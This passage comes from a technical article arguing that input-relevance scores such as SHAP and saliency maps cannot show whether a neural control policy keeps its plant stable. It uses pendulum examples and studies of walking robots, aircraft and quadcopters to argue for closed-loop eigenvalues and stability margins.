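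In Amidar, where the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Researchers hypothesised that the policy used the score to guide its route, and they tested this by changing the display in four ways: resetting it occasionally, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. Each change affected the rewards the policy collected, to different degrees, usually because the player died early. The saliency of the score followed nearly the same course in every case, and changes in saliency were only weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The saliency map correctly showed that the display influenced the policy, but it gave no indication of which changes to the display would reduce the reward most.

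The third hypothesis was that enemies become salient as they approach because the policy has learned to attend to nearby ones. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance had no consistent relationship with its saliency. When the team changed the enemies' positions, the absolute correlation was below 0.07 for all five enemies.

None of the three hypotheses held. This does not show how often such claims fail, because Atrey and colleagues picked striking behaviours from two games and used one training algorithm. Their policies also choose among a few discrete moves based on images, so a small change in an image can leave the move unchanged. With a pendulum controller, nearly any change in the angle alters the torque a little, and the meaning of an input such as angular velocity is already known.

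Inferring a policy's strategy from an input's high score is just as uncertain for a motor controller, though. The same remedy applies and is easier to use, because an engineer can put the simulated plant into a state where the claimed strategy implies a specific behaviour, then run the control loop.

### Choosing sensors for a walking robot

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, report the best evidence in favour of relevance scores for continuous control. They trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, to get up after a fall, to trot and to bound. The policies received 64 inputs of nine types:

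- joint positions, joint velocities and joint torques (12 each)
- foot positions relative to the body (12) and foot contacts (4)
- the direction of gravity, which shows how the body is tilted (3)
- the body's position, linear velocity and angular velocity (3 each)

Each input's relevance at a time step was the sum of its absolute integrated gradients over the robot's twelve joint commands, computed against a baseline of zeros. The overall average was then subtracted, negative results were set to zero, and the rest were added up over the whole motion. Joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity were the four highest-ranked types of input and together made up about 80 per cent of the relevance. The same four ranked highest for trotting and bounding on rough ground and at gait frequencies from 1 to 5 Hz.

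The 80 per cent figure depends on some of these choices. Cutting off everything below the average removes inputs with a small but constant influence. The ranking also leaves out a clock signal that tells the trotting and bounding policies where they are in the gait cycle. When included, this signal received 28 per cent of the relevance for trotting and 38 per cent for bounding, more than any type of sensor reading. The robot's knees bend between 52.5 and 154.5 degrees, so they cannot reach the baseline of zero. Their large distance from that baseline can raise a knee's score even when the knee hardly moves.

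Yu and colleagues tested the ranking by training new policies on only the top types. On an average of five measures, such as speed, posture and torque, these policies reached 94.7 per cent of the original policies' performance for getting up (using two of the four top types), 99.1 per cent for trotting (using three) and 93.7 per cent for bounding (using all four). Policies that received only the five low-ranking types reached 12 per cent of the original speed when trotting and 6 per cent when bounding. For getting up, one such policy did about as well as the others, but training succeeded much less often. The four top types were also enough to learn pacing and galloping.

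In simulation, the retrained policies coped with sensor noise at twice the level measured on real robots, 10 per cent changes in the robot's mass, rubble, and a 10-kilogram box thrown at the robot at 11 metres per second.

This is a success for the scores, because the ranking came before the retraining, which could have contradicted it. The result shows which sensors are enough to learn the task. It does not show what the original policy would do if one of its sensors failed, because retraining produces a different policy that can make up for missing inputs. For example, foot positions follow from joint positions by geometry, so a retrained policy can do without them whatever their scores. The comparison also changed both the inputs and the starting poses. The policies with fewer inputs started their training episodes from poses that the team had chosen for each gait, while the original policies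 started from random ones.

### Feedback that bypasses the network

The low rank of joint velocity needs particular care. The policy in this study does not set the motors' torques. It runs 25 times a second and outputs a target position for each joint. A separate controller then computes the torque 1,000 times a second:

τ = K_p·(q_d − q) − K_d·q̇,

where q_d is the target, q the measured position and q̇ the measured joint velocity. K_p is 100 newton-metres per radian and K_d is 5 newton-metres per radian per second. A joint turning at 2 radians per second therefore meets a braking torque of 10 newton-metres, when the most its motor can deliver is 33.5. The robot uses joint velocity all the time, outside the network.

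The ranking supports the conclusion that the *network* does not need joint velocities as long as this inner loop has them. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the motor encoders, which measure both position and velocity, so their hardware advice is sound. But someone who read the ranking as a list of what the robot can do without might remove the damping.

The same thing can happen with the pendulum. If the motor's electronics supply the −1·ω term and the network computes only −15θ, the loop behaves exactly as before, but the velocity's relevance is now zero under every method. If the engineer then disconnects the velocity signal, the rod swings back and forth around upright without settling. A relevance score covers only the feedback that passes through the network, so an engineer has to know which part that is before drawing conclusions about the machine.

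### Explanations with a proof

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) defines explanations strictly enough for a computer to prove them. An explanation of a decision is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee that the network chooses the same action, whatever values the other inputs take. For a sequence of decisions, the explanation lists certain inputs at certain steps, and fixing them must force the entire sequence of actions. A program called a verifier checks an explanation by searching for a counterexample.

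The sequence version needs a model of the plant, because the state at one step limits what is possible at the next. Using that model makes the explanations much shorter. On a simple grid-navigation task, explaining each step separately and joining the results took 35 input values on average, while explanations that used the transitions between steps took about 7. In one example, part of the robot's location data at the start and one sensor reading at step six, five values in total, were enough to force eight moves.

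The team then used SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around one input) to select the same number of inputs as the proved explanation, and checked whether those inputs guaranteed the actions. The table gives the share of selections that did.

| Task | Method | One step | Two steps | Three or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | LIME | 15% | 1% | 0–2% |
| Grid navigation | SHAP | 2% | 0% | 0% |
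| Wheeled robot | LIME | 20% | 0% | 0–2.1% |
| Wheeled robot | SHAP | 23% | 2% | 0–2% |

The test is harsh because the proved explanations are as small as the method can make them, so a single wrong input is usually enough to make a heuristic explanation fail. SHAP also estimates average contributions and was not designed to find sets of inputs that guarantee a decision. Still, people read the top few SHAP inputs as the reason for an action, and here that reading was wrong at least three times out of four, even for one step.

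These networks were tiny, with two layers of 8 or 32 units, and chose among three or four discrete actions. The definition would need a tolerance to cover continuous actions. If the pendulum's angle is fixed at 0.1 radians while its velocity varies between −1 and 1, the torque can vary from −0.5 to −2.5, so the angle alone guarantees the direction of the push but not its strength. Proofs also take a lot of computation. Checking a whole sequence at once found the smallest explanation within the time limit for only 30 per cent of the grid sequences. The best method tested, which works backwards from later steps, found it for 99.7 per cent.

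### Removing inputs and running the loop again

Some recent tests have used much larger policies with continuous actions. Vision-language-action models control robot arms using camera images, a written instruction and the arm's own sensors. Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, propose relevance maps for those models that produce actions by gradually refining random noise. They masked the image regions that the maps marked as relevant, let the simulated robot carry on, and recomputed the regions each time the policy planned new movements. The maps identified important regions far better than a random choice of the same size. They also did better than a simpler method that averages the network's attention weights on one set of tasks, until the masks covered most of the image, but results on the other set were mixed.

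The maps therefore contain information about the closed loop. However, the method scores the sum of the squared outputs and discards negative contributions, so a map can show that a region matters for how strongly the arm moves, but not which way the region makes it move.

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, compared how much an input affects the next action with how much it affects success on the whole task. They split each of 30 simulated manipulation tasks into three to six phases, then ranked combinations of a phase and a kind of input, such as the wrist camera during the first phase, in two ways. The first ranking used how much replacing the input changed the next action, which is close to what a relevance score measures. The second used Shapley values for task success, which they estimated by replacing inputs and running the robot again from the start.

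They then replaced the top-ranked units and measured how much the success rate fell. On a scale where higher is better, the ranking by immediate action scored 0.67, the ranking by repeated runs 0.81, and a random ranking 0.28. Judging an input by its effect on the next action was much better than chance, but it missed some of what the task depended on. The test somewhat favours the ranking by repeated runs, because both measure task success. Leaving out one unit at a time and running the loop again scored 0.78, which was not clearly different from the 0.81 for repeated runs.

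In some pairs of units, a later input could compensate for the loss of an earlier one. The later input's average contribution to success rose from 0.025 to 0.082 when the earlier input was missing, so a score computed with all inputs present would understate that contribution. For many of these pairs, the robot still completed the task without returning to its original path.

Kim and Park's ranking takes about 1,700 to 3,200 simulated runs per task, and each task has one fixed starting state. An engineer who can run these simulations already has a model of the plant, and control analysis can use that model to draw conclusions about many starting states at once.

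## From input gradient to feedback gain

Control analysis starts from the gradients that gradient-based saliency programs already compute, those of a policy's outputs with respect to its inputs. Arranged in a table with one row per output and one column per input, these gradients form what machine-learning researchers call the policy's *Jacobian* and control engineers call the *feedback gain matrix*, K. The pendulum policy u = −(15θ + 1·ω) has one output, so its matrix has one row, K = [−15, −1]. A nonlinear network has a different K at each state, and engineers usually look first at K at the target state.

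*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) describes a policy whose Jacobian equals its gain matrix. The network receives only a reference motion, such as a recorded backflip, and outputs a matrix K_t and a vector k_t for each moment. The action is K_t·s_t + k_t + â_t, where s_t is the state of the simulated body and â_t holds the joint angles from the recording. K_t does not depend on s_t, so the gradient of the action with respect to the state is K_t. This restricts the policy to linear feedback that changes only with time, but it still learned backflips and parkour about as well as an ordinary network, and the extracted gains controlled a physical four-legged robot with an arm.

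During training, Xie and colleagues penalised the sum of the squared entries of K_t, because large gains turn small changes in the state into rapid changes of command. The penalty greatly reduced jitter without task-specific tuning. The size of the gradient is therefore useful evidence about jitter, even without a model of the plant. However, a small gradient is not evidence that the machine stays up, because a policy that always outputs zero has the smallest possible gradient and lets the pendulum fall.

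### Joining the gain to the plant

Write the pendulum's state as x = (θ, ω). Near upright, the plant is

x' = A·x + B·u, with A = [0, 1; 9.8, 0] and B = [0; b],

where a semicolon starts a new row and x' is the rate at which the state changes. Substituting the policy u = K·x gives

x' = (A + BK)·x, with A + BK = [0, 1; 9.8 − 15b, −b].

Many textbooks define K with the opposite sign and write A − BK. Either way, the motion is a combination of terms that change as e^(λt), where the numbers λ are the *closed-loop eigenvalues*. For the pendulum they are the solutions of

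λ² + b·λ + (15b − 9.8) = 0.

Small deviations die out if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and some grow if any eigenvalue has a positive real part. An imaginary part means the rod swings back and forth as it settles or diverges.

With b = 1, the eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 2.2i. The rod swings through upright about every 1.4 seconds, and after each full cycle the swing is about a quarter as wide as before. Replacing the one-kilogram weight with one of 1.67 kilograms lowers b to 0.6. The eigenvalues become +0.64 and −1.24, so the lean eventually doubles about every 1.1 seconds. A rod released at rest 0.1 radians from upright passes 0.5 radians after a little over three seconds. The policy is the same network in both cases, so its gradients at any given state are unchanged.

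| Plant and policy | Gradients for angle and velocity | Eigenvalues | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, original policy | −15, −1 | −0.5 ± 2.2i | Swings and settles |
| b = 0.6, original policy | −15, −1 | +0.64, −1.24 | Falls |
| b = 1, velocity term removed | −15, 0 | ±2.3i | Swings for ever |
| b = 1, velocity term reversed | −15, +1 | +0.5 ± 2.2i | Swings wider and wider |

The last row shows why control analysis keeps the signs. A saliency map of absolute gradients gives 15 and 1 for both the original policy and the reversed one, although one settles the rod and the other makes it fall. Control analysis also keeps the units, because A and BK must have the same units to be added. Measuring the angle in degrees changes entries of both A and K but not the eigenvalues.

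Relevance percentages can also make a necessary input look minor. At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.2, the velocity received 12 per cent of the relevance, but without it the oscillation never dies out in this frictionless model. The loop requires both some damping and an angle gain that exceeds 9.8 when multiplied by b. A larger angle gain cannot make up for missing damping, whereas relevance scores divide a single total between the inputs. Small differences in the shares can also hide large differences in behaviour. Raising the angle gain from 15 to 17 would keep the heavier rod upright, but it would increase the angle's share of the relevance only from 88 to 89 per cent.

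### Same scores, different plants

The two pendulums illustrate a general argument:

1. A relevance score is calculated from the policy, an observation and perhaps a baseline. The plant is not part of the calculation.
2. The same policy can therefore run on two different plants and have the same scores at every observation.
3. The loop can be stable on one of these plants and unstable on the other, as it is with b = 1 and b = 0.6.

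So no rule that uses only the scores can classify both loops correctly. Computing scores at more states or choosing a better scoring method does not help. The argument also applies to any other analysis of the policy alone, including a complete understanding of every weight in the network.

One could object to the first premise because some scores do use data from the plant. For example, an engineer could collect SHAP's background observations from the running loop. But for a linear policy with inputs drawn independently, only the average of the background affects the scores. If the heavier rod falls left as often as right, that average is upright and motionless for both pendulums, and the scores are −1.5 and −0.2 in both cases.

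The behaviour scores of Beechey and colleagues depend on the states that the policy visits, so they can differ between these two pendulums. Suppose each episode starts with the rod at rest and leaning slightly. As the heavier rod falls, its state approaches the line ω = 0.64θ, so either input nearly determines the other, and the two get almost equal credit. The lighter rod swings back and forth, so the same angle occurs with many velocities, and the angle gets nearly all the credit.

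An even split can also occur in a stable loop. With strong friction at the pivot (9 newton-metres per radian per second), the lighter rod creeps back to upright along the line ω = −0.55θ. Either input again determines the other, and the credit is again about even. The velocity has the same sign as the angle when the rod falls and the opposite sign when it creeps back, which the engineer can see in the recorded data without computing any scores.

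Outcome scores depend on the plant through the return. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining chosen behaviours of a policy, distinguishes a local version, which hides inputs in one state, from a global version, which hides them in every state. The global version would score the two pendulums differently. The angle matters a great deal to the return on the lighter pendulum, where hiding it makes a balanced rod fall, but less on the heavier one, where the rod falls either way.

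Computing these scores requires running or modelling the loop. Beechey and colleagues suggest estimating the returns by running the policy in its environment. The calculation includes the return with all inputs present, and on the heavier pendulum that run already ends in a fall. The scores show which inputs the result depends on, but they are not needed to predict the fall. They can also miss the cause of the fall. *BXRL* notes that a variable deeply embedded in the dynamics can score zero if knowing it does not improve the policy's decisions. If a sensor reported the pendulum's mass and the policy ignored it, the mass could score zero even though it determines whether the rod falls.

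Another objection is that a reader of the explanation may know the plant. An engineer who knows that 15b must exceed 9.8 can predict from the gradient of −15 that the heavier rod will fall. This is correct, but the engineer has then combined K with A and B, which is control analysis. Signed gradients are still valuable because, at the target state, they are all the information about the policy required to analyze the linearized loop.

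### Policies made of linear pieces

Real networks are not linear, but networks with ReLU units consist of linear pieces. Each unit is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the action is a linear function of the observation plus a constant. A *linear region* is a set of observations with the same pattern of active units. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as

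f(x) = W_r·x + b_r for x in region r,

where b_r is the constant. The matrix W_r is the product of the network's weight matrices after removing the connections of inactive units. It is the gain matrix K in that region, and a program can compute it exactly.

*Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) studies the simplest case, a plant whose state is a single number. A ReLU controller with one hidden layer and no bias terms then has only two gains, one for positive states and one for negative states, however many hidden units it has.

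A network can have more regions than distinct feedback gains. The four-unit pendulum network used to illustrate layer-wise relevance propagation has four regions, separated by the lines 10θ + 2ω = 0 and 5θ − ω = 0, but its gain is [−15, −1] in all of them.

*Visualizing and Understanding Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Cohan, 2021) draws the regions for a toy task in which a policy moves a point along a line to a target. The regions became finer during training, especially around the target. This suggests that policies might learn precise control by dividing the most visited part of the state space into many small pieces.

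Cohan and colleagues tested that idea in 2022 on simulated walking, running and swimming robots, using 18 network designs with 32 to 192 units. They counted regions by following the straight line between successive states and finding every point where a unit switched on or off. The number of crossings along the final policy's trajectory rose by only about 50 per cent during training. Trajectories of random actions had similar densities of regions. Along the trajectories that the policy produced at each stage of training, the density fell, because the trajectories' length grew faster than the number of crossings. They conclude that training mainly fine-tunes the function and adds few new pieces.

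This is encouraging for control engineers, who often build controllers from linear pieces. In *gain scheduling*, they design a linear controller for each of several operating conditions, such as flight speeds, and switch between them. But Cohan and colleagues counted regions without comparing the gains or including the plant, so we can't tell from the counts whether any of their control loops was stable.

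To find out how a deviation develops as a trajectory crosses regions, one has to combine the gains with the plant at every step. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (2026) gives the formula:

dx_t/dx_s = product of (f_x + f_u·π_x) over the steps from s to t − 1.

Here f_x and f_u are the plant's derivatives with respect to state and action. They correspond to A and B in a discrete-time model, and the policy's Jacobian, π_x, corresponds to K. If the same matrix multiplies the deviation at every step, deviations decay to zero when all its eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1.

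Checking each matrix separately is not enough when the matrix changes. For example, [0, 2; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 2, 0] have only zero eigenvalues, so a loop that always used one of them would eliminate any deviation in two steps, but a loop that alternated between them would quadruple some deviations every two steps.

### Recovering the gains of a flight controller

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023) used SHAP in a way that comes close to control analysis. They studied a small neural controller for a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation II business jet. The controller has one hidden layer of ten units and keeps learning during flight. They trained it to follow a changing pitch rate close to stall, the point at which the wings abruptly lose lift, and to follow a changing roll rate while the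 aircraft's nose pointed 13 degrees to one side of the airflow. The aerodynamics are strongly nonlinear in these conditions, so a nonlinear control law would not have been surprising.

They computed SHAP values against 200 background samples from each flight segment and plotted every value against its input. The points lay almost on straight lines, and for a linear policy the slope of each such line is a gain.

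To check the result, they rebuilt the controller from the slopes, fed it the recorded states and compared its commands with the original ones. The aileron and rudder commands matched closely, but the elevator commands did not when a single set of slopes covered the whole segment. The network's weights varied by less than 10 per cent within that segment, which was enough to change the gains noticeably. The match improved when they split one segment into ten parts and one cycle of the slower manoeuvre into six. They describe the result as an extreme form of gain scheduling, in which the policy stays nearly linear while its slopes keep shifting. The policy became slightly curved only during sudden stalls and recoveries.

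The check compared single commands in recorded states. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen did not fly the rebuilt controller, so errors could not accumulate through the loop.

They used their knowledge of aircraft to judge stability from the sign of each slope. A larger pitch rate produced more elevator deflection, which pushes the nose down, so they called this relation stabilizing. The slope for pitch angle had the opposite sign and looked destabilizing, but they thought it might compensate for a time lag or for the aircraft's natural damping. They also left several rudder and aileron slopes undecided, because their effect on stability depends on the relative strength of competing aerodynamic effects.

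These questions are hard to settle by checking the sign of each gain separately, because the eigenvalues depend on all the gains together. The learning algorithm already estimated how the aircraft's state responds to its previous state and to the control surfaces. These estimates correspond to A and B, so combining them with the slopes would have given approximate closed-loop eigenvalues for each segment.

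The signs of the rudder slopes did give one useful hint, that the policy was neglecting the yaw rate, which its reward did not include. In the recording, the yaw rate was slowly growing. Other behaviour came from outside the fixed policy that SHAP analysed. The aircraft recovered from several stalls, but a simple conventional controller recovered about as well, so the paper attributes the recoveries to the aircraft's natural stability. In the last 25 seconds of one run, the learning process diverged and the elevator began to chatter. The SHAP analysis excluded that period, so the study provides no evidence that the scores would have given a warning.

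### Gains on something the policy cannot observe

Some policies respond to quantities that are not among their inputs. In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) trained recurrent networks, which have a memory, to push a mass along a line to a target, given its position but not its velocity. A saliency map of the current input therefore has no entry for velocity, even if the network estimates velocity from earlier positions and uses it to brake.

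Ger and Barak recovered the missing gain from the behaviour. They recorded the position, the true velocity and the action, and fitted

u ≈ −k₁·position − k₂·velocity.

Together with the plant, these *effective gains* give the closed-loop matrix [1, 1; −k₁, 1 − k₂]. If k₂ is zero and k₁ is positive, the eigenvalues are 1 ± i√k₁. Their magnitude, √(1 + k₁), is greater than 1, so a policy that responds only to position makes the mass swing wider and wider.

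The networks learned such a policy first. It reduced the average error within the 50-step training episodes, although the oscillation would have kept growing in a longer run. The training error then stayed nearly flat while the networks learned to represent velocity in their memory. This plateau ended when the eigenvalues of the loop fell below 1 in magnitude. Ger and Barak could see these stages in the eigenvalues of the network and plant together, but not in those of the network alone.

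They also trained an identical network, without a plant, to imitate a finished controller's responses to random inputs. Its imitation error fell only modestly, while its closed-loop error rose to a sharp peak before recovering.

The plant in this study was linear and known exactly, and the effective gains are only a linear fit to a nonlinear network. Even so, the result is good evidence that closed-loop eigenvalues can reveal an instability that is not apparent in short episodes.

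### Fitting a linear model to recorded behaviour

When a plant is too complicated to linearize by hand, an engineer can fit a linear model to recordings. *Koopman theory* describes a nonlinear system by many functions of its state, chosen so that their evolution is approximately linear. Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, used the current state and several earlier ones as this enlarged description, z, and fitted

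z(t+1) = A·z(t) + B·u(t).

During training, he then tracked the largest eigenvalue magnitude of A and the rank of the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …], which is the number of independent directions in which the actions can move the model.

On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, one training algorithm made little visible progress for 1,000 rounds. Late in that period, the eigenvalue magnitude was falling and the rank was rising. Redman suspected that the policies were improving in a way the reward did not reflect, so he trained them for another 1,000 rounds. The reward began to rise and was much higher by round 1,600. The result is an average over 25 trained policies, but it covers only one task and one algorithm.

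These eigenvalues summarise recorded behaviour and do not establish that the loop is stable, because they belong to A and not to A + BK. If the plant were exactly linear and the fit perfect, A would be the same for every policy, but it can change during training as the policy visits different parts of a nonlinear plant. It is also hard to separate the effects of state and action in recordings of a running loop, because the policy computes the action from the state.

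Their meaning also depends on the task. Redman reads a falling magnitude as growing stability on CartPole and a lunar-landing task, but as a useful move away from stability on Acrobot, where the policy has to swing a two-part arm upwards. All three tasks had discrete actions and gave the policy the full state.

### Eigenvalues that leave out the plant

Eigenvalues can also describe the policy separately from the machine it controls. In *SALSA-RL* (Li and Maulik, 2026), an encoder turns the previous action into a longer list of numbers, z. A trained network computes a matrix M from the current state. The program then replaces z with (I + M)z, where I is the identity matrix, and a decoder turns the result into the next action. If all eigenvalues of I + M have magnitudes below 1, z tends to shrink at that state.

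These eigenvalues describe how the policy generates its actions, which the paper calls *latent dynamics*. Their calculation uses neither the plant's A nor its B. Li and Maulik distinguish them from closed-loop stability and call them a "diagnostic proxy" for how regular the policy is.

The proxy sometimes gave an early warning. In a hovering task with a simulated lander, latent instability spiked several steps before crashes, while the motion still looked normal. But magnitudes above 1 also occur in healthy behaviour. The magnitude stayed close to 1 during successful balancing on CartPole, and it can exceed 1 at regular points in a walking robot's stride. The paper leaves measuring the false-alarm rate to future work.

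They also tested a pendulum with gravity raised from 10 to 15 and mass from 1 to 1.1. The policy could no longer bring it upright, and it kept swinging. One measure of growth over a whole cycle rose from 0 to as much as 0.96 because the modified pendulum visited different states. This rise does not show that the method detected the heavier pendulum, since the network computes M only from the policy's input, and M is the same for both pendulums at any given input. The run used to calculate the measure had also already shown the swinging. On the normal pendulum, the measure was 0, meaning that latent deviations neither grew nor shrank, even though the physical rod settled upright.

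### Far from the reference state

Closed-loop eigenvalues are computed from the right system, the controller and plant together, but they describe only small deviations from an equilibrium. The calculation also assumes that the plant model is exact and that the motor has no delay. If the largest real part of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, the linearization does not determine whether the full system is stable.

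Even a stable linear loop can be unsafe. Suppose someone pushes the lighter pendulum so that it passes upright at 2 radians per second. With the eigenvalues −0.5 ± 2.2i, the rod eventually settles, but in the linear model it first leans to about 0.65 radians. If the written limit is 0.5 radians, the rod exceeds it before settling.

Limiting the motor's torque makes the difference larger. With the limit of 2 newton-metres, the rod falls when released from rest at 0.25 radians, even though K and the eigenvalues at upright are unchanged.

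*Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) gives an example with no motor limit. Its controller responds to an error, the error's accumulated total and its rate of change. The eigenvalues of the linearized loop are 10/11 and 0.5 ± 0.5i, all with magnitudes below 1, so small errors shrink to zero. But the plant contains a term that grows with the square of the error. When the error starts at −3 and the other two quantities start at zero, this term overwhelms the feedback and the state diverges. With a second controller, which adds its own squared-error term, the state diverges when the error starts at −7. Both loops have the same linearization at the target, so its eigenvalues cannot show how large an error either controller can correct.

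## Stability margins under delay and model error

Closed-loop eigenvalues describe the engineer's model of the loop, which can differ from the real machine. The load may be heavier than in the model, the motor may deliver less torque than the policy commands, and every action arrives late because sensing, computing and moving take time. A *stability margin* is the amount of such error that a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, and even a stable loop can have almost no margin.

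Engineers commonly use three margins to describe how much a control loop can change and remain stable. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the action's effect on the plant can change. The *phase margin* is the angle by which an oscillation can shift on its way round the loop, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. The *delay margin* is the extra time an action can take to reach the plant.

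### The pendulum's margins

The gain margin follows from the condition 15b > 9.8, so b can fall from 1 to about 0.65. The motor can lose 35 per cent of its strength, or the weight can grow from 1 kilogram to 1.53. In this model, which has no delay, b has no upper limit.

If the policy acts on the state of τ seconds ago, the angle has since changed by about τ·ω. The policy therefore works with θ − τω, and its angle term becomes −15θ + 15τ·ω. The added term, 15τ·ω, pushes the rod in the direction it is already moving. It cancels the damping term, −1·ω, when 15τ = 1, a delay of about 67 milliseconds.

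The exact calculation uses oscillations. Imagine cutting the loop between policy and motor and driving the motor with a torque that swings back and forth at ν radians per second. (This works only on paper, because a real rod would fall during the test.) The policy responds to the rod's motion with a torque wave of its own, which equals the original wave multiplied by

G(ν) = b·(15 + iν) / (ν² + 9.8).

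If G is exactly 1, the returning wave is identical to the original. With the loop closed again, the oscillation would sustain itself, and the loop is on the border of instability. With b = 1, the returning wave at ν = 2.3 is the same size as the original but about 9 degrees ahead of it, and this lead is the phase margin. A full cycle at this frequency takes 2.7 seconds, so a delay of about 66 milliseconds cancels the lead, and any longer delay makes the oscillation grow.

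That is not much time for a digital controller. Yu and colleagues' walking policy, for example, runs 25 times a second, so it holds each command for 40 milliseconds. This has roughly the effect of a 20-millisecond delay, and the sensors and computation add more.

### What the relevance scores show of the same loop

A larger relevance share for the velocity does not always mean a more robust loop. Suppose further training adds damping by raising the velocity gain from 1 to 5. The tolerated delay grows from 66 to about 240 milliseconds. At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.2, the velocity's contribution changes from −0.2 to −1.0 newton-metres, and its share of the relevance rises from 12 to 40 per cent. Raising the gain again, to 20, increases this share further but does not make the loop more robust.

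| Velocity gain | Velocity's share of the relevance | Frequency where the wave returns at equal size | Phase margin | Tolerated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2.3 rad/s | 9° | 66 ms |
| 5 | 40% | 3.8 rad/s | 52° | 240 ms |
| 20 | 73% | 19.5 rad/s | 88° | 79 ms |

The velocity's share keeps rising, but the tolerated delay falls almost back to where it started. With a gain of 20, the loop responds to much faster oscillations. A full cycle takes only a third of a second, so even a phase margin of 88 degrees allows a delay of only 79 milliseconds. The lower limit on b is 0.65 in all three rows because it depends only on the angle gain.

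The saliency scores describe each policy correctly, but they contain no information about time. The effect of a delay depends on how long it is relative to the response time of the policy and plant together.

### Optimal control and robustness

One might expect a policy that performs as well as possible to be robust as well. Control theory has a precise answer for the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), the best possible controller for a linear plant when the cost is

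J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt.

The matrix Q weights deviations and R weights control effort. The optimal action is linear in the state, with gain K = −R⁻¹BᵀP, where P solves the Riccati equation, Q + AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP = 0. For every plant with one motor and every valid choice of Q and R, this controller keeps the plant stable when its gain is multiplied by any factor above one half, and its phase margin is at least 60 degrees. The pendulum policy has a phase margin of 9 degrees, so it cannot be the optimal regulator for any valid Q and R.

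An LQR controller has a guaranteed phase margin of at least 60 degrees, but the delay it can tolerate depends on the crossover frequency. A 60-degree margin allows about 450 milliseconds of delay at 2.3 radians per second but only 10 milliseconds at 100 radians per second.

The guarantee also assumes that the controller can measure the full state. If it has only noisy measurements, the optimal solution adds a *Kalman filter*, which estimates the state from a model and the measurements so far. The combination is called LQG, where the G stands for the Gaussian noise it assumes. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that LQG has no guaranteed stability margins.

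The proof is a counterexample with two state variables:

x₁' = x₁ + x₂ + w, x₂' = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v.

The controller sees only y. The disturbance w has intensity σ, the measurement noise v has intensity 1, and the cost is q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Let m be the motor's true strength divided by the strength that the filter assumes. The loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f > 0,

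where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). As q and σ grow, both conditions close in on m = 1. With q = σ = 1,000, a motor that is 0.1 per cent too strong already destabilises the loop, and so does one that is 3 per cent too weak. The controller is still optimal for the plant in the model.

Doyle's result means that an optimal controller can be fragile once it relies on an estimator, so engineers have to check the margins of each design. The same applies to neural policies that have to infer part of the state, such as the recurrent networks that Ger and Barak trained to work without a velocity sensor.

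Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned Doyle's example into a reinforcement learning task in *React to Surprises*. They chose it because the optimal policy is so close to unstable ones that a small change in the network's parameters can make it unstable. Their comparison policies added a trained network's output to that of a stable basic controller. In simulated episodes of 100 seconds, some of these policies had a lower cost than the basic controller and appeared stable, but they diverged in longer runs.

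The proposed design gives the network only the differences between the measurements and a model's predictions of them. If the network is stable on its own and the model is exact, the whole loop is stable whatever the network has learned. Policies with this design came close to the optimal cost and stayed stable in the long runs.

Barbara and colleagues also varied the plant, training policies to balance a pole on a cart with the pole's mass drawn at random between 0.14 and 0.35 kilograms. A recurrent network added to a basic controller did well over most of that range but diverged with the lightest poles, and only after the training horizon had passed. For the pendulum, the danger is a heavier weight. Whether lighter or heavier loads cause trouble depends on the whole loop, so an engineer who tests only heavy loads could miss a failure like this one.

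### Delay margins of neural networks

At the target state, the delay calculation works for a network in the same way as for a linear policy. Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, take the network's Jacobian as K and solve

det(A + BK·e^(−λτ) − λI) = 0

for increasing delays τ, until some λ reaches a real part of zero. Only the feedback term carries the factor e^(−λτ), because gravity and drag act without delay.

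They applied this to 27 networks that steer a simulated quadcopter, moving in a vertical plane, to a hover. The networks had one to nine hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 units, and had learned from 11.8 million examples of optimal actions. All 27 were stable without delay, but became unstable at delays of 22 to 140 milliseconds, depending on the network.

The networks with a single hidden layer copied the optimal actions least accurately but tolerated the most delay. Their average errors were roughly three to five times as large as those of the deeper networks, but they tolerated delays of 134 to 140 milliseconds, compared with 22 to 91 for the deeper networks. Among the deeper networks, neither depth nor width clearly predicted the delay margin. The speed of recovery without delay did not predict it either. One network reduced deviations to a tenth within 0.89 seconds and tolerated 24 milliseconds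 of delay, while another took 1.97 seconds and tolerated 140.

The team calculated these limits for small deviations from hovering, using a model with five state variables, and did not test them on a real quadcopter. The calculations show that two accurate, stable networks can differ several-fold in the delay they tolerate.

### Accurate networks that fail to stabilise

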